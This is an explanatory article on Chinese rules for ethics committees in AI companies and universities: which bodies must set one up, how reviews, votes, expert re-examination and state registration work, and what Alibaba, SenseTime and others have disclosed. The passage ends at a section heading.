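# Science and technology ethics committees in Chinese AI companies and universities

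## Where does the duty to set up an ethics committee come from, and whom does it bind?

A science and technology ethics committee (科技伦理委员会) is a Chinese company, university, research institute or hospital's internal body for reviewing the ethics of its own research. "Science and technology ethics" is the official Chinese term for the values and norms that research and technology development must follow. The person in charge of a project submits a plan, and the committee can approve it, ask for changes or refuse it. The committee can also halt work it has already approved. Its members are technical specialists and people trained in ethics and law, and they must include people from outside the institution.

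The ethics committee model comes from medicine. In 1994 the Chinese Medical Association's ethics society proposed that hospitals set up ethics committees, and rules for medical research followed. According to *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), a client briefing from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, regulators widened their attention from life science and medicine to research in general as AI and gene editing developed. The general rules of 2023 still reflect the medical origin, since applicants may have to submit consent forms and documents on where laboratory animals came from.

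### From a Party decision to ministry rules

The policy began with the Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission, the Communist Party body, headed by Xi Jinping, that approves major reform plans. At its ninth meeting, on 24 July 2019, the commission approved a plan for a national science and technology ethics committee (China Daily, *国家科技伦理委员会(guójiā kējì lúnlǐ wěiyuánhuì)*, 2019). The committee was to advise the government on research-ethics rules. The decision came less than a year after a Chinese scientist claimed to have created the first genome-edited babies (Jia, *China approves ethics advisory group after CRISPR-babies scandal*, 2019).

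Committees inside companies entered the policy two years later. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) recounts that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published draft guidelines in July 2021 calling on universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal review committees, and then encouraged leading technology companies to do so. The Deepening Reform Commission approved the guidelines at its 23rd meeting, on 17 December 2021, as reported by the state news agency (新华社, *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第二十三次会议强调 加快建设全国统一大市场提高政府监管效能 深入推进世界一流大学和一流学科建设*, 2021). The meeting also covered the national market, business regulation, elite universities and private pensions. Xi named five principles there (human wellbeing, respect for the right to life, fairness, control of risk, and openness), and the same five appear at the start of the document that followed.

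That document is the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions). The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in March 2022, and the Chinese text is in 新华社's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022). The draft was titled "Guiding Opinions". A translator's note in *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats dropping "Guiding" as lowering the document's authority. But the change of issuer suggests greater authority, since the two general offices rank well above a single ministry.

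The Deepening Reform Commission approved the policy twice, but no later rule gives it a task in reviewing projects, registering committees or supervising anyone. MOST and nine other bodies then issued the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) with 科技部's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), a notice in which they state that a different Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, had agreed to the text. The notice is dated 7 September 2023, MOST published it on 8 October, and the 2023 Measures took effect on 1 December.

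The national legislature passed only one of the documents behind this duty, the Science and Technology Progress Law. The law's 2021 revision calls for better ethics rules, and 顾, 尤 and 郑 (2023), in *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》*, count this change among the signs that research ethics had become a higher priority for the state. The 2023 Measures cite both the law and the 2022 Opinions as their basis. In Han Kun's later briefing, 顾 and colleagues describe the law and the Opinions as broad guidance with little that an organisation could put into practice. The Measures, a ministerial notice marked "trial", therefore set out the procedure, but they rely on other laws for penalties.

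On 20 March 2026, ten bodies, this time led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), adopted rules specific to AI, the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial). These 2026 AI Measures took effect that day, though MIIT did not announce them until 3 April. In its official explanation, 工业和信息化部's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), MIIT describes the 2023 Measures as the general rule for every field and the AI Measures as an adaptation of it. The 2023 Measures remain in force and apply to anything the AI Measures do not cover.

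MOST guides ethics supervision across the country and takes advice from the national ethics committee, whose secretariat it provides. MIIT, with other departments, leads on the ethics of AI and can interpret the AI Measures. Other ministries supervise their own sectors, and provinces supervise their own territory. In 2023, MOST alone was to publish the list of higher-risk activities that need a second review by outside experts, but MIIT and MOST now draw up the AI list together. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, did not sign the 2023 Measures, but SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) lists it among the ten issuers of the AI Measures.

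In January 2022 Sheehan judged MOST's approach the lightest of three then competing in Beijing, because it left companies and researchers to supervise themselves. He thought that industrial and medical uses of AI might allow a ministry like MIIT to take a role. That is roughly what happened, and by May 2026 MIIT had also started a pilot programme for AI ethics review in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, as reported in Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

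### Who must have a committee

English summaries of the 2026 rules tend to be sweeping. The newsletter Geopolitechs says in the introduction to its translation, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), that all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development must establish ethics committees. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives much the same account.

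Article 4 of the 2023 Measures requires an organisation to set up a committee only if it works in life sciences, medicine, AI or a similar field and its research touches on "ethically sensitive areas" (科技伦理敏感领域). Any other organisation that needs ethics review may set one up if its circumstances call for it. The 2022 Opinions already contain the requirement to set up a committee in almost the same words.

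Translation has probably caused some of the confusion. CSET's English version of the Opinions puts an "or" between the two conditions, so that working in AI would be enough by itself to require a committee. The Chinese text has no "or", and the second condition limits the first. *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (Jiang, 2023), in China Daily, correctly reported that institutions in the three fields need a committee if their research subjects are "ethically sensitive".

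The August 2025 public draft of the 2026 AI Measures used a different test for the duty to set up an ethics committee, but the final text dropped it. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) gives the draft in English.

| Text | Who must set up a committee |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 Opinions | Organisations in life sciences, medicine, AI and similar fields whose research touches ethically sensitive areas; others according to their circumstances |
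| 2023 Measures, Article 4 | The same organisations; others that need ethics review may do so |
| August 2025 draft of the AI Measures | Organisations in AI "with the necessary prerequisites" |
| 2026 AI Measures, Article 9 | Organisations in AI, in line with "the relevant requirements of Article 4" of the 2023 Measures |

Under the draft, the duty to set up a committee depended on whether an organisation was able to run one. The final version returns to a test based on what the organisation works on. The draft would have required a committee at a large company with harmless products, but might not have required one at a tiny company with risky products. The final wording reverses that, at least on paper.

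Article 9 could also be read as requiring every organisation engaged in AI activities to set up a committee, since all such organisations are its grammatical subject. Article 4 would then govern only how they do it. This reading seems weaker, because Article 9 itself repeats Article 4's requirements on staff, premises, funding and independence, so the cross-reference to Article 4 would add almost nothing. Article 12 of the AI Measures also provides for organisations that have no committee, whose projects go to an outside service centre. However, MIIT's explanation does not settle the point.

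Every organisation is responsible for managing the ethics of its own research. The duty to submit a project for review also applies more widely than the duty to have a committee. Under the AI Measures, it covers research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A company without a committee must therefore send any such project to an outside reviewer. The summary in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* conflates these two duties by stating that every organisation doing potentially problematic research must have a committee.

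### What counts as "sensitive"

Neither the 2022 Opinions nor either set of measures defines "sensitive". At least in Chongqing, local rules do not define it either. The guidelines that the city's science and technology bureau issued in December 2024 repeat the sentence about sensitive areas without explaining it (重庆市科学技术局, 2024). They do widen the range of activities that need review to include the sale, purchase and operation of AI products. A Chongqing business that merely buys an AI system may therefore face a review, but the guidelines do not clarify who needs a committee.

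The nearest thing to official guidance on what counts as sensitive research is the list of activities that need a second, expert review. Its three AI entries are human–machine systems with a strong effect on behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety is at stake. A company building any of these would find it hard to argue that its work is not sensitive. But the rules don't define sensitive research by this list, and work that isn't on it may still be sensitive. A firm that trains a model to find scratches on phone screens probably falls outside Article 4, while a maker of hiring software could argue either way.

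Lawyers have mostly advised caution. 顾 and colleagues read the duty as covering only companies that work in sensitive areas and have a substantial need for review, with drug and medical-device developers as their clearest examples. They complain that the fields named in Article 4 are vast and still growing, and that the rules do not give industry the firmer boundary it needs. They advise companies that might be covered to prepare early. Tan and Sun, two lawyers at Taylor Wessing's Shanghai office, go further in their commentary *China*. They think it is prudent to set up a committee rather than rely on the argument that the work is not sensitive. They add that international companies need their own committee even though the rules allow outside review.

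A third firm, Zhong Lun, leaves the condition out. Its *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research* tells clients that enterprises in fields like life sciences, medicine and AI have a legal obligation to set up committees. This misstates Article 4, but following the advice does a client little harm, because an unnecessary committee is a modest expense and a missing one could be a breach. The same reasoning may explain why the unconditional version of the rule has spread so easily.

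The legal scholar 赵 (2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, finds the scope of AI ethics review vague and argues that the state should compel organisations to form review committees only where they work in sensitive research fields, because ethics review rests on social norms without compulsory force and yields a moral judgement on whether research is reasonable. The proposal is close to what Article 4 already provides, and someone would still have to decide which fields are sensitive.

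### Online services

Companies that run recommendation feeds or generate synthetic media have a separate duty, whether or not their work counts as "sensitive". According to Zhong Lun, Article 7 of the rules on recommendation algorithms requires providers to have management systems and technical measures for ethics review, and Article 7 of the rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video) requires them to have a system for managing such review. The recommendation rules took effect in March 2022 and the deep synthesis rules in January 2023, according to Han Kun's overview *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), so both predate the 2023 Measures.

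As Zhong Lun describes them, the two articles call for a review system but do not mention a committee. They still matter for the 2023 Measures, which also cover any activity for which another rule requires ethics review. A short-video platform therefore cannot avoid review by arguing that its recommendation algorithm poses no ethical risk.

The stronger pressure to set up a committee may come from filing, the separate registration of algorithms and generative AI services with the internet regulator. The law firm Zhong Lun reports that, in practice, an active committee has become a vital criterion when AI companies register their algorithms, but it cites no official text for this. Geopolitechs says the 2026 AI Measures require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file, but the articles it translates contain no such requirement. They provide only that a project may skip the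 second, expert review where filing or a similar procedure already makes ethics a condition.

If Zhong Lun is right about filing, a company with a public-facing algorithm needs a committee in practice, however "sensitive" is defined. A laboratory that never offers a service to the public does not have to make this filing, so whether it needs a committee depends on how the undefined term "sensitive" in Article 4 is interpreted.

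## How does a committee review an AI project, and what must be registered with the state?

The 2026 AI Measures set out what the applicant submits and what reviewers examine. Some basic rules, including how many votes an approval needs, appear only in the 2023 Measures. Under Article 35 of the 2026 Measures, the 2023 rules apply to anything the newer text doesn't cover.

### The committee and the application

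A committee needs at least seven members, including a chair. Under the 2023 Measures, in CSET's translation, it should include members of different genders as well as the specialists and outsiders already mentioned. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years. Under the newer text, a committee reviewing AI should include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

The organisation must ensure that the committee can work independently. But neither text specifies who appoints the members or how many must come from outside, so a company could apparently fill six of the seven seats with its own employees. Members must withdraw when they have a conflict of interest, but each committee writes its own procedure for handling conflicts.

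The person in charge of a project has to apply before starting, because the 2023 Measures treat work without approval as a violation. For an AI project the file has three parts:

- a plan covering the purpose, people and funding, how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system, and what product it expects to make for which users;
- an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring them, limiting them and responding to emergencies;
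- a signed promise to respect research ethics and integrity.

The committee therefore starts from a risk assessment written by the people whose work it is judging. It can consult outside advisers, who have no vote, but no article requires it to test the system. Local forms may require less information than the national rules do. The sample application form in Chongqing's guidelines has boxes for the project's purpose, scientific basis, procedure, risks and value, but none for training data or algorithms. The city issued the form more than a year before the AI Measures, so an AI developer who completed only that form today would not meet the national requirements.

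An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee can't do the review, sends the project to a service centre. Under the 2023 Measures, it had to commission another organisation's committee. Provinces and ministries can set up service centres within existing organisations, and the centres must have full-time staff able to do ethics reviews. The centres also provide training and advice. They can carry out the second, expert review described below, but a centre can't do both reviews of the same project.

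### The meeting and the vote

The committee first decides whether to accept the application, and if documents are missing, it must list all of them at once. It then chooses a general, simplified or emergency procedure, depending on how likely and serious the risks are and how urgent the work is.

The general procedure requires at least five members to attend the review meeting. For AI projects, they must include technical, applied, ethical and legal experts, as listed in Article 10 of the AI Measures. That list does not mention outsiders, but the membership list used in the 2023 Measures does, so it is unclear whether an AI review meeting can be held with only employees present.

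A decision needs the support of at least two-thirds of the members present. The AI Measures don't repeat this rule, but it should still apply through Article 35. A project therefore needs four votes when five or six members attend, and five votes when seven attend. Four is the fewest votes that can approve a project in a meeting, and it is also a majority of the smallest permitted committee.

The threshold also applies to refusals. If five members split three to two, they can neither approve nor reject the project, and the rules do not specify what happens next. The requirements are even looser for service centres, because the AI Measures only allow them to use the committee rules as a reference.

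### What the reviewers look at

Article 15 of the AI Measures gives reviewers six headings.

| Heading | Main questions |
| --- | --- |
| Human wellbeing | Does the work have scientific and social value? Do the benefits justify the risks? |
| Fairness | Did the developers choose training data and design the system reasonably? Do they guard against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation"? |
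| Control and reliability | Can the system cope with extreme conditions and interference? Can users steer it and step in? Is there a plan for monitoring and emergencies? |
| Transparency | Do the developers reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks? Do they use effective technical means to make it explainable? |
| Accountability | Do logs record what happens to data, algorithms and models at each stage? Do the staff have suitable qualifications? |
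| Privacy | Do the developers protect private data when they collect, store, process and use them? |

"Algorithmic exploitation" refers to problems such as software that pushes delivery riders too hard. Geopolitechs describes the six headings as an operational system of indicators, which seems too generous because the article contains no thresholds and prescribes no tests. One committee might want specialists to attack a model before calling it robust, while another might accept a paragraph in the application. MIIT's explanation lists incomplete standards and a shortage of governance tools among the problems companies face, and the AI Measures encourage work on both.

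Lawyers at Han Kun expect the emphasis to vary by product. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, treat wellbeing and control as the main issues for emotional AI because of the risk to users' mental health. For robots that people form relationships with, they put more weight on accountability and privacy, because a robot can injure someone and its sensors record bystanders who don't notice. This is legal advice, and the AI Measures do not rank the headings.

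### Decision, appeal and follow-up

The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the file to approve the project, ask for changes and review it again, or refuse it. In complicated cases it can extend the deadline by any length of time, but it must give a new date.

The middle option in the Chinese text (修改后再审) requires another review after the applicant has modified the project. Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification", which suggests that the project can go ahead once the changes are made. The 2023 Measures allow both outcomes, and the list in the AI Measures ends with the equivalent of "etc.", so committees may still be able to approve a project on condition of changes.

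An applicant who disagrees with a committee's decision has three working days to appeal to that same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide again within seven working days. Neither text provides for an appeal to anyone else.

After approving a project, the committee checks it again, generally at least every 12 months, to see whether the team has kept to its plan and safeguards. The person in charge of the project must report changes in its risks, and the committee can suspend or stop the work. When software changes every few weeks, the committee relies heavily on the developer's own reports between yearly checks.

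A committee can use the simplified procedure for new projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, for small changes to an approved project that don't worsen its balance of risk and benefit, and for routine follow-ups. The chair picks two or more members to do the review. If they disagree, have doubts or reach a negative view, the case moves to a full meeting. Two people can therefore approve a low-risk project, but only a full meeting can refuse one. The more readily a committee accepts that projects are low-risk, the more of them can be approved by two people.

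The committee has 72 hours to complete an emergency review, or 36 hours for its part if outside experts must also review the project. The 2023 Measures forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

### When outside experts must look again

Some projects need expert re-examination, a second review that a ministry or provincial authority organises after the committee gives preliminary approval. The general list of 2023 has seven entries, including work on human embryos and brain implants. The list published with the 2026 AI Measures keeps only the three AI entries, which cover human–machine systems, algorithms that sway public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems.

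A hypothetical private company in Chongqing is developing software to shut down parts of a chemical plant without waiting for an operator. The software belongs on the list because it is highly autonomous and used in a dangerous setting. Five members of the company's committee meet and four vote in favour. The company then applies to the authority that Chongqing has designated for AI ethics. An enterprise owned by the central government would apply to the relevant ministry instead.

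The authority appoints a panel of at least five, including specialists in the technology and experts in ethics and law. Nobody from the company's committee can sit on it. The panel checks whether the committee's opinion complies with the law and whether it assessed the risks and safeguards reasonably, taking account of the state of China's technological development. Because the panel mainly reviews the committee's judgement, a file with little detail could limit what it learns, although it can ask the committee and the developers for explanations.

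Approval needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the panel's experts, counting any who are absent, so a panel of five again needs four votes. The authority must reply within 30 days of receiving the application, and the company's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The committee can hardly overrule a rejection, because carrying out a listed project that has not passed re-examination violates the 2023 Measures. If both bodies use all their time, the company waits about two months. Afterwards the committee checks the project at least every six months, and if the risks change in a major way, the project must go through both reviews again.

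### The exemption for services that file

Article 26 of the AI Measures lets an organisation skip expert re-examination on two conditions. The AI activity must already need registration, filing or administrative approval, for example under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and those procedures must take compliance with ethical requirements into account. The corresponding 2023 article mentioned only "administrative examination and approval" and similar measures, so the new text makes it much clearer that filing can count. MIIT presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

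The chemical-plant software would probably not benefit, since it isn't an online service for the public. Suppose another company is developing a general chatbot for the public. If the chatbot can influence public opinion, it is on the list. But the company must probably also file with the internet regulator, because that duty covers services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a guide from the law firm Guantao, 王 and 杨 advise companies to read this phrase broadly, as potentially covering any service that provides information to the public.

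The filing test and the list's entry on public opinion therefore cover many of the same systems. If filing is enough for the exemption, that entry would matter mainly for systems that never become public services, and the chatbot's only review devoted to ethics would be the one by its developer's own committee. Article 26 does not remove that first review. It also leaves the chatbot on the list, so the six-monthly checks should still apply, though the text does not say so explicitly.

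It is uncertain whether filing is enough to skip re-examination, because neither the AI Measures nor MIIT's explanation confirms that any particular filing procedure meets the condition on ethics. Companion chatbots have had their own rules on emotional manipulation since July 2026, but in discussing them 段 and colleagues say only that a company may skip re-examination if the filing procedure already includes ethical requirements. A company could argue that the filing procedures for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media meet this condition, because the rules for both require a system for ethics review.

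The exemption also has a timing problem. The rules on recommendation algorithms, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, require a provider to file within ten working days of starting the service, but ethics review applies earlier, during research and development. A company that relied on the exemption would skip that review because of a filing it had not yet made.

### Does filing require proof of ethics review?

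Neither the AI Measures nor the official guidance on filing requires proof of ethics review, although Geopolitechs says that filing requires it. Such a requirement would make the exemption easier to defend, because the regulator would at least know that a committee had looked at the project.

Guangzhou's undated municipal filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents for an algorithm filing: a letter of commitment, a statement on how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a security self-assessment, and the text for publication. The separate filing for large language models requires much more, including details of training data, a security assessment, a privacy policy, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts. Provincial officials examine the documents and test the model before the national regulator does its own review. The guide lists no certificate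 or decision from an ethics committee.

One of these documents could still include a question about ethics. The statement on algorithm security would be a natural place for it, but the guide doesn't reproduce the form. The security self-assessments could also be anything from cursory to comprehensive, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank that examined the registry's user manual.

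Officials may also ask for things that no published list contains. ChinaTalk heard repeatedly that the procedures are poorly formalised and constantly changing. Zhong Lun's report that an active committee helps in practice could therefore be right, but these documents don't support the claim about proof as a description of the written rules.

### What goes on the state platform

Ethics registration is separate from filing and is done with MOST through the National Science and Technology Ethics Management Information Registration Platform. On 19 January 2024, seven weeks after the 2023 Measures took effect, Shanghai's science and technology commission announced in *关于开展科技伦理管理信息登记的通知* that the platform was open. The commission told universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies in the city to register any committee they set up and any listed project they carried out.

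Articles 43 to 45 of the 2023 Measures set the deadlines, and the AI Measures apply them to AI.

| What the organisation submits | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| The committee's members, charter and working rules | Within 30 days of setting it up |
| Each listed project's plan, with the results of the ethics review and expert re-examination | Within 30 days of approval |
| A report on the committee's work in the previous year | 31 March |
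| A report on the progress of listed projects | 31 March |

Organisations must also update their committee and project entries when something changes. Service centres now have to register and report each year too. A project that isn't on the list doesn't need its own entry, so the state would normally learn of it only through the committee's annual report, if at all.

*国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册*, a November 2023 user manual by the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, describes how the platform works. To register a committee, the organisation's administrator creates an entry and authorises someone to complete it. That person adds the members and uploads the documents, and the software runs a validation check. The administrator then reviews the entry and submits it to MOST. For a listed project, the research team enters the plan and supporting files, and the committee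 adds the results of the ethics review and re-examination. The administrator can then return the entry for correction or submit it to MOST.

Every human check in this sequence takes place inside the organisation. Supervising departments can search and open the entries, but the manual describes no button for approving or rejecting them, and it does not explain what MOST does with the entries it receives. Officials may well follow up by other means, but a committee's presence on the platform shows only that the organisation submitted the committee's details, and is weak evidence that anyone in government assessed them.

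The public sees even less, because every type of user in the manual has to log in, and the manual describes no public page where a customer or journalist could look up a company's committee. By contrast, the internet regulator publishes lists of the algorithms and models that have completed filing. The 2023 Measures call for organisations to make their review system and procedures public, but this does not cover individual decisions.

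Chongqing collects extra information. By 31 March each year, organisations there send the city's science and technology bureau a form listing the committee's budget and the number of meetings, projects reviewed under each procedure, appeals, follow-up reviews and training sessions. The form has no field for refusals. The log that committees keep lists each project's name, procedure, reviewers and date, but not the outcome. Votes are recorded on each meeting's decision sheet, so the bureau would have to ask for those sheets to find out how often a committee turns projects down.

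## Which companies and universities have set up committees, and what have they disclosed?

The state platform has no public page, so outsiders learn about a committee mainly from what its organisation publishes. Alibaba and SenseTime have described theirs at some length. Both set up their committees before the 2023 Measures and have since added procedures for reviewing projects. Neither company's latest account gives the number of projects reviewed or refused.

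### Alibaba

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, founded its committee in 2022. Its news site, Alizila, marked the launch with an interview, *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*. Cheng Li, then the chief technology officer, was to head the committee, which was to include seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy, along with staff from Alibaba's research division and its legal and compliance teams. The interview doesn't give the number of staff members, so it is unclear whether the independent experts had a majority.

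The committee proposed six principles: putting people first, inclusiveness and integrity, safety and reliability, privacy, trustworthiness and accountability, and openness. Cheng wanted it to become "a gatekeeper for tech innovation", but his examples were engineering work, such as a special section for new products so that a recommendation algorithm favouring top sellers wouldn't bury small merchants. He didn't describe any way to submit a project to the committee or any power to refuse one, so at its launch it looked more like a body for setting principles than one for reviewing projects.

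Alibaba has since written rules for ethics review, but its six principles have barely changed. The *2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告* (2026), its sustainability report for the year to 31 March 2026, lists three sets of group rules, covering general ethics, ethics review and AI security. Each business in the group also has a standing ethics body and writes its own detailed rules.

Alibaba's review covers the same range of ethical risks as the 2026 AI Measures, which took effect eleven days before the company's reporting year ended. Reviewers identify and assess the risks, follow a procedure suited to the technology and the level of risk, and monitor for changes during the project.

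Alibaba also reviews what it releases as open source, including datasets, code and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output). The company says it does this because open-source projects spread widely and are hard to trace afterwards. For these releases, the check beforehand matters more than any follow-up, because a committee can suspend an online service but can't recall files that other people have downloaded.

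The report's ethics section doesn't name the chair or any members, so it is unclear whether the seven outsiders from 2022 still serve. It also doesn't mention a power to stop projects, although Alibaba states a few pages earlier that security experts in its cloud business can veto a product's design. The ethics committee should have a similar power, since the national rules let every committee refuse a project, but Alibaba doesn't explain who would use it or how.

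Alibaba gives no review figures, although it gives figures for much of its other work in the same chapter. It reports that it handed 37 cases of employee corruption to the judicial authorities, blacklisted 48 suppliers and carried out 11 special privacy audits. It also reports inspecting its main businesses under the new AI security rules. On ethics, it reports 60 live broadcasts in a public education series.

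Data security and anti-corruption report directly to the board's compliance and risk committee, while ethics reports to a management committee under the board's sustainability committee. *Responsible tech for a sustainable future*, on Alibaba's corporate website, lists technology ethics as one of that management committee's three working groups, alongside supply chains and diversity. The extra layer may make little difference to routine reviews, but if a large business disputed a refusal, the ethics reviewers would have to go through it to reach the board.

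### SenseTime

SenseTime, which began with image recognition and now also builds large AI models, has disclosed more. It founded its committee in January 2020, according to its web page *AI Ethics and Governance*. That was six months after the Deepening Reform Commission approved the plan for a national ethics committee, and eighteen months before MOST asked companies, in draft guidelines, to set up their own. In a November 2022 report, SenseTime presents the committee partly as a response to national policy.

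At the time of that report, the committee answered to the board and had six listed members: four company executives, with backgrounds in technology, engineering, law and ethics, and two outside experts. If those six were the whole committee, it had one member fewer than the 2023 Measures (translated by CSET) require. SenseTime's 2025 documents still mention inside and outside members but don't give a number. The committee has since passed an official certification, so it probably now has at least seven members.

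Zhang Wang, a SenseTime vice-president, was the chair in both 2022 and 2025. The text of the 2022 report describes the two outsiders only as authorities in their fields. Much of the outside advice SenseTime mentions comes from universities it works with. Professors Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University helped to steer the 2022 report. According to SenseTime's December 2025 brochure on its ethics work, the company founded an AI ethics research centre with Ji's university in 2021 and joined a committee at Xue's institute the same year. Companies often find expertise this way, but outside advisers can still have ties to the company.

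#### How SenseTime reviews a product

At SenseTime, the business team opens a ticket on an internal platform and fills in a checklist about the product's design. Ethics staff then give the product one of five risk grades. The company's sustainability report for 2025 defines the grades by a product's effect on safety, individual rights, fair markets and the environment (SenseTime, 2026).

| Grade | Which products | What happens |
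| --- | --- | --- |
| E0 | No machine learning or other AI functions | No ethics review |
| E1 | No obvious effect | Mainly self-checks |
| E2 | Indirect or potentially important effect | Dedicated assessment; follow-up on some products after release |
| E3 | Direct effect | Strict review throughout; follow-up on every product after release |
| E4 | Contrary to the law or to SenseTime's principles | Banned |

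The team must redesign or drop a product graded E4. For products graded E1 to E3, the team supplies more information before release, and ethics staff decide whether the product can launch. If the product fails this review, the team makes changes and tries again. After release, ethics staff can ask for documents or for help with user surveys.

In the brochure, SenseTime also states that it can reject a proposal, halt development or withdraw a product already on sale. Alibaba describes no power this broad in its report. But SenseTime describes the power as the company's, and it isn't clear that the committee could use it against the wishes of senior management.

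SenseTime's committee may see few products. It handles strategy, major decisions and policy, while a secretariat runs daily business and working groups below it do the rest, including AI ethics review, standards, information security and public relations. The national rules normally require committee members to meet and vote, but SenseTime doesn't describe either step. Its staff may screen everything and pass the cases that legally need review to the members, but the company doesn't explain when a product reaches them.

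The process also has no step for expert re-examination, and SenseTime's grades don't follow the official list of higher-risk projects. SenseTime sells a video analysis platform, SenseFoundry, which cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Dubai and Singapore have deployed. SenseFoundry looks like an E3 product under the company's definitions because it directly concerns public safety and individual rights, but SenseTime doesn't publish the grades it gives.

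The system has also become more selective. In 2022 the company wrote that every AI product had to go through the ethics review platform at approval, launch and in operation. By late 2025 it was relying on self-checks for low-risk products and spot checks for medium-risk ones. This is probably a better use of the reviewers' time. It also makes the initial risk grading more important, and for that grading the reviewers rely on a form the product's own team fills in.

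SenseTime builds its three review stages around the approval, launch and sale of products, so research that doesn't lead directly to a product fits them less well. The company doesn't explain how the stages apply to a release like NEO, an open-source design for models that handle both images and text, which it developed with a university in Singapore and released in October 2025. Alibaba explicitly includes open-source releases in its reviews.

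#### The certification

SenseTime was one of the first AI companies invited to a certification pilot run by MOST and the State Administration for Market Regulation, and its committee's management system passed in January 2025. This is better evidence than an entry on the registration platform because it suggests that someone outside the company assessed the committee. But SenseTime's brochure doesn't include the criteria or the assessor's findings. A management-system certificate would normally be evidence that suitable procedures exist, but much weaker evidence that the committee's individual decisions were good.

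Alibaba reports that its cloud business and its workplace app DingTalk are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and that its Qwen language model is certified under a Chinese security standard for generative AI. Neither certification is specifically for an ethics committee.

SenseTime's brochure has three pages on how a review works and fourteen on partnerships, appointments and awards. Its timeline of representative cases includes no product that the company refused or withdrew on ethical grounds. SenseTime lists a public report on ethics review and management among its goals for 2026–27. If that report includes the number of products in each grade and the number that failed, it will be far more useful than anything the company has published so far.

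### Megvii, Tencent and other companies

A published list of members can be wrong. Megvii, another Chinese image-recognition company, was one of the few firms with an ethics committee when the Berlin think tank MERICS surveyed the field for *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021). The committee was supposed to make recommendations to the board based on internal investigations and a whistleblowing procedure. But one of its listed international members said he had never joined, and MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything.

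Megvii's committee was formally only advisory, which is a weak position when the customer is the state. MERICS notes that the government is often a major client of Chinese AI companies as well as their source of policy support, and contrasts the companies' ethical pledges with their sales of facial recognition and ethnic-minority analytics to the security services. To stop such a sale, an advisory committee would have to persuade the board.

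At that time most companies had only principles. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, published a set in 2018 that MERICS considered the most detailed from any Chinese company. Under them, AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Baidu, the search company, also had principles, but MERICS found that few companies had turned such commitments into concrete procedures. Tencent's *2025年环境、社会及管治报告* (2026) lists "responsible AI" as a topic under product governance, next to privacy and data security, but this heading doesn't show whether a committee reviews individual projects.

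Alibaba and SenseTime are a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Ant Group (payments), Baidu, iFlytek (speech technology) and the newer model developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax differ from them in size, age and business. Article 4 may well require some of these companies to have a committee, but whether they have one has to be checked company by company.

### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

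The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body with its own research institutes, universities and companies. Its Party group issued implementing opinions for all of them on 12 October 2022, seven months after the national 2022 Opinions and almost a year before the 2023 Measures. The implementing opinions bind, for example, the University of Science and Technology of China, which has the text on its website, but not universities outside the academy, such as Tsinghua.

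The academy's rule on which units must set up a committee may be broader than the national one. It covers units working in life sciences and medicine, agriculture and the environment, AI and similar fields, "as well as" (以及) units whose research touches sensitive areas. On this reading, working on AI is enough to require a committee. But 以及 could also join two conditions that a unit must meet together, which would put the rule in line with the national one.

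Unlike the national documents, the academy's opinions explain what "sensitive" covers. The list is open-ended and has nine entries. Those most relevant to AI are:

- work affecting basic rights such as privacy and informed consent;
- work that may influence people's health, values or freedom to make their own decisions;
- work aimed at particular groups that may treat them unfairly;
- the use of personal data;
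- work that may conflict with public safety, cultural traditions or social order.

This list clearly covers a recommendation system trained on users' personal data, but probably not software that finds scratches on phone screens. Whether the national rules cover hiring software is debatable, but it would be hard to leave off this list because it uses personal data and can discriminate.

#### Review before funding

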